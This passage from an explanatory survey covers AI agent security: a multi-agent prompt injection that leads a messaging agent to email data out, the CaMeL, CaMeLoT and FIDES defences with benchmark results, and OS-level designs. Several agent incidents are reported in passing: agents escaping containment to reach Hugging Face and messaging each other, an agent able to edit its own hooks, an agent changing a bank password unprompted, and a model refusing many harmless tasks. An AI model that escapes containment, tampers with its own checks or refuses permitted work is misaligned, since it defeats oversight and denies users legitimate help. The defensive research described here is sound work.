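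The first two agents correctly treated the record as data. But the coordinator then pasted the summary into its instruction to the messaging agent, which treats the coordinator as its user. The messaging agent's privileged model read the hostile text as part of a trusted request and added a line to its program to email the details out.

The researchers' fix, multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions and data, and its interpreter rejects any instruction that contains a tool's output. They tested it on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with 949 attacks for each combination of model and setup.

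| Model | Attacks succeeding, no CaMeL | Attacks succeeding, CaMeL in each agent | Tasks completed, no CaMeL | Tasks completed, CaMeL in each agent | Tasks completed, multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
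| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

No attack succeeded against multi-CaMeL with any model. But GPT-5.5 also resisted every attack without it, so on this benchmark multi-CaMeL reduced GPT-5.5's task completion by 20.6 percentage points with no measurable security gain. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this result does not show that GPT-5.5 is immune, since stronger attacks that adapt to the model have beaten every frontier model in large tests. The case for using CaMeL with the newest models therefore depends on its design, because the attacks in this benchmark are too weak to measure its benefit.

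Claude Fable 5's scores are low partly because it refused many harmless tasks. On the 45 tasks without refusals, it completed 91.1% without protection and 84.4% with multi-CaMeL. On a second benchmark for managing industrial equipment, GPT-5.5 fell from 87.5% to 79.5% and Fable 5 from 88.4% to 67.9%. More capable models tend to lose less performance, but not consistently.

Most of the lost tasks failed because the whole program was written before the agent had seen any data. A CaMeL agent can follow only the paths in its program, so it can't add a step when it turns out to need one, as an ordinary agent can. In some cases a sub-agent couldn't find data for the right dates and returned data for nearby ones, and the program continued without detecting the mismatch. Every test also ran with no policies on data, so a deployment that added them could lose more tasks.

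Another weakness of CaMeL is that it checks each tool call only when the program reaches it. Suppose a company requires approval before anyone disconnects a computer from its network. A plan without the approval step might spend a long time analysing an alert, then fail when it tries to disconnect the computer. CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks every path through the program before any of it runs. If a path breaks a rule, the checker returns that path so the model can repair the plan. To keep the check manageable, CaMeLoT simplifies loops, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

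### An audit of defences

Li and colleagues graded common defences on Anderson's three criteria for a reference monitor. They counted a defence as verifiable only if someone could check its policy in advance.

| Defence | Non-bypassable | Tamper-proof | Verifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| System-prompt rules; markers around untrusted text | No | No | No |
| Training the model to rank instructions or separate them from data | Partly | No | No |
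| Hooks on tool calls; information-flow control; limits on tool use; proactive monitoring | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Rules in a constraint language; formal policy enforcement; host sandboxes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Rules in the prompt fail because the text they are meant to control can override them, so Li and colleagues conclude that a reliable check has to run outside the model.

The grades apply to types of mechanism, and individual products can fall short of them. Hooks score well on resistance to tampering, but Cursor's agent could write its own hook settings. Lahav broke out of Microsoft's sandbox, although sandboxes get full marks. Li and colleagues' experiments also found path checks that could be bypassed through the shell, and a monitoring model whose input included text the agent controlled. They therefore conclude that enforcing security outside the model is necessary but not sufficient.

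### An operating system beneath the agent

Some researchers want to rebuild the operating system beneath the agent. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), mostly Tencent engineers, propose one such design in *AgenticOS*. They argue that a user authorises a task, such as summarising a project's results, but an ordinary operating system gives the agent general powers to open files, connect to networks and start programs. An attacker who takes over the agent can combine those powers to do almost anything.

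In AgenticOS, an agent starts with a manifest, a declaration of what it may read, where it may write, which sites it may contact and which actions need a person's approval. The system builds an interface containing only those functions. If the manifest doesn't mention the network, the agent has no function for reaching it. The design has four layers:

- The **Ghost Kernel** isolates agents from one another and allocates memory and processor time.
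- The **Logic Shutter** compares each request with the manifest and labels data.
- The **Agent Capsule** is the restricted environment where the agent runs.
- The **Semantic Boundary Gateway** holds the passwords and communicates with outside services.

AgenticOS is a concept, without a working system or measurements. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that existing software wouldn't run in it unmodified, and that an agent could still leak data slowly through the timing or length of permitted messages. The manifest also brings back the problem of issue 745, because the agent submits it but the security analysis assumes that it comes from a trusted source. The design bans running arbitrary programs but permits running unit tests, which are programs that a coding agent may have written itself.

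*Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) proposes keeping Linux or Windows and adding a control layer on top. The model proposes an action, and ordinary code checks the permissions and budget, runs the action in a sandbox and logs it. Sharma and Shah concede that some rules, such as one about sensitive documents, may need a classifier that can be wrong. The code can reliably enforce the classifier's verdict whether or not it is correct.

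Shipped products have simpler versions of these protections. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, Claude Code combines a model's assessment of each action with permission rules and an optional sandbox that the operating system enforces. Codex CLI has its kernel sandbox, and ChatGPT has Lockdown Mode and read-only connections for idle dots. These product features mostly limit which tools, files and servers an agent can use. CaMeL and FIDES also track where each piece of data came from, which is necessary to distinguish Bob's address from an attacker's.

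### Wrong policies and permitted harm

A reference monitor enforces whatever policy it is given, even a bad one. A policy is correct only if it matches the user's request on every decision that might come up. Nobody can check this directly, because a request like "don't share sensitive data" doesn't define *sensitive*. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* reports that existing tools for translating requests into formal policies usually have a language model write the policy, with no guarantee that it is correct. This puts the model, which is unpredictable, back into the trusted computing base.

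The paper calls this an open research problem. It suggests restricting the language of requests and policies to make checks more reliable, and measuring how far a policy might depart from the request. Neither approach would help much when a user hasn't decided what they want.

Permitted actions can also do harm. In FIDES, a hostile email can make the quarantined model return an empty summary, which the agent then sends as if nothing were wrong. In CaMeL, untrusted data can determine which of the program's existing branches runs, though it can't add new ones. If a program pays an invoice whenever a web page contains the word "approved", anyone who can edit the page can trigger the payment.

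One FIDES test went wrong with no attacker involved. The user asked the agent to change a bank password if it found a suspicious transaction. The transaction descriptions were untrusted, so the agent saw only amounts and dates. It judged a large payment suspicious and changed the password without reading what the payment was for. The benchmark counted this as a success, and no policy forbade it.

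FIDES also doesn't stop observers from inferring some private information from an agent's actions. If an agent emails a specialist only when a medical test is positive, anyone who sees that it sent an email learns the result, whatever the email contains. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would require blocking almost every visible action after the agent reads something private.

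### Attacks on the enforcing code

The checking code can have flaws. Peters-Gill and colleagues report that CaMeL's interpreter sometimes fails to track a label. Suppose a program sets `approved` to "yes" and changes it to "no" only if a web page contains a warning. If there is no warning, the change doesn't run, and the interpreter may still label `approved` as trusted even though its value depended on the page. Multi-CaMeL has the same fault, so its guarantee holds only where the interpreter tracks data correctly.

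A stronger objection is that capable agents will find such flaws themselves, as OpenAI's agents did before they reached Hugging Face. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* replies that OpenAI's containment broke the principles. The package service made outside requests on the agents' behalf, so mediation was incomplete. It also let the agents leave messages for one another, which violated the information flow principle, and gave them far more network access than fetching packages required.

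This explains the failure well, but it is partly hindsight, because an investigator can name the principle that the system failed to follow after any escape. The paper acknowledges that building a complete boundary is difficult, especially around large, general-purpose services. Its comparison of explicit policies with training is more convincing. People can read and analyse a policy before an attack. If the enforcement works, they can also tighten the policy knowing that everything it used to forbid is still forbidden, an assurance they don't have when they retrain a model.

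The paper also addresses the opposite objection, that better models will make outside checks unnecessary. It argues that a model's interpretation of an ambiguous request is a poor basis for authorisation, and that the model's behaviour can vary between runs.

### Where the operating-system analogy fails

An operating system relies on its processor to enforce privilege rings. Li and colleagues compare the model to a processor but advise against trusting it to enforce anything. The runtime must therefore enforce security without the kind of hardware support that makes a kernel's checks hard to bypass.

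An agent also can't adopt the processor's rule against running data as code, because it may need to follow instructions in the documentation for an unfamiliar tool. A digital signature could show who wrote the documentation, but not whether following it is safe.

Labels also work less well for a model than for an operating system, which can keep two files separate and track which program read each one. A model mixes everything in its input, so the only safe assumption is that its output depends on all of it. After a long session, every result carries every label, and the policy blocks nearly everything. CaMeL and FIDES avoid this by keeping data away from the main model, which is also why they complete fewer tasks. Researchers are trying to measure how much each input affects an output, but this would give only an estimate, whereas a kernel keeps a definite record.

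Li and colleagues list five problems that no operating-system defence solves directly. An agent writes its own audit log, trusts the session it reloads, has no reliable clock, and spends money whenever it uses tokens. The fifth problem is that an agent's tools report errors as text, whereas a kernel returns fixed codes. A hostile tool can therefore reply that access failed and that the agent should retry with the administrator's key. The runtime could replace such messages with fixed codes, but the model often needs the details to work out what went wrong.
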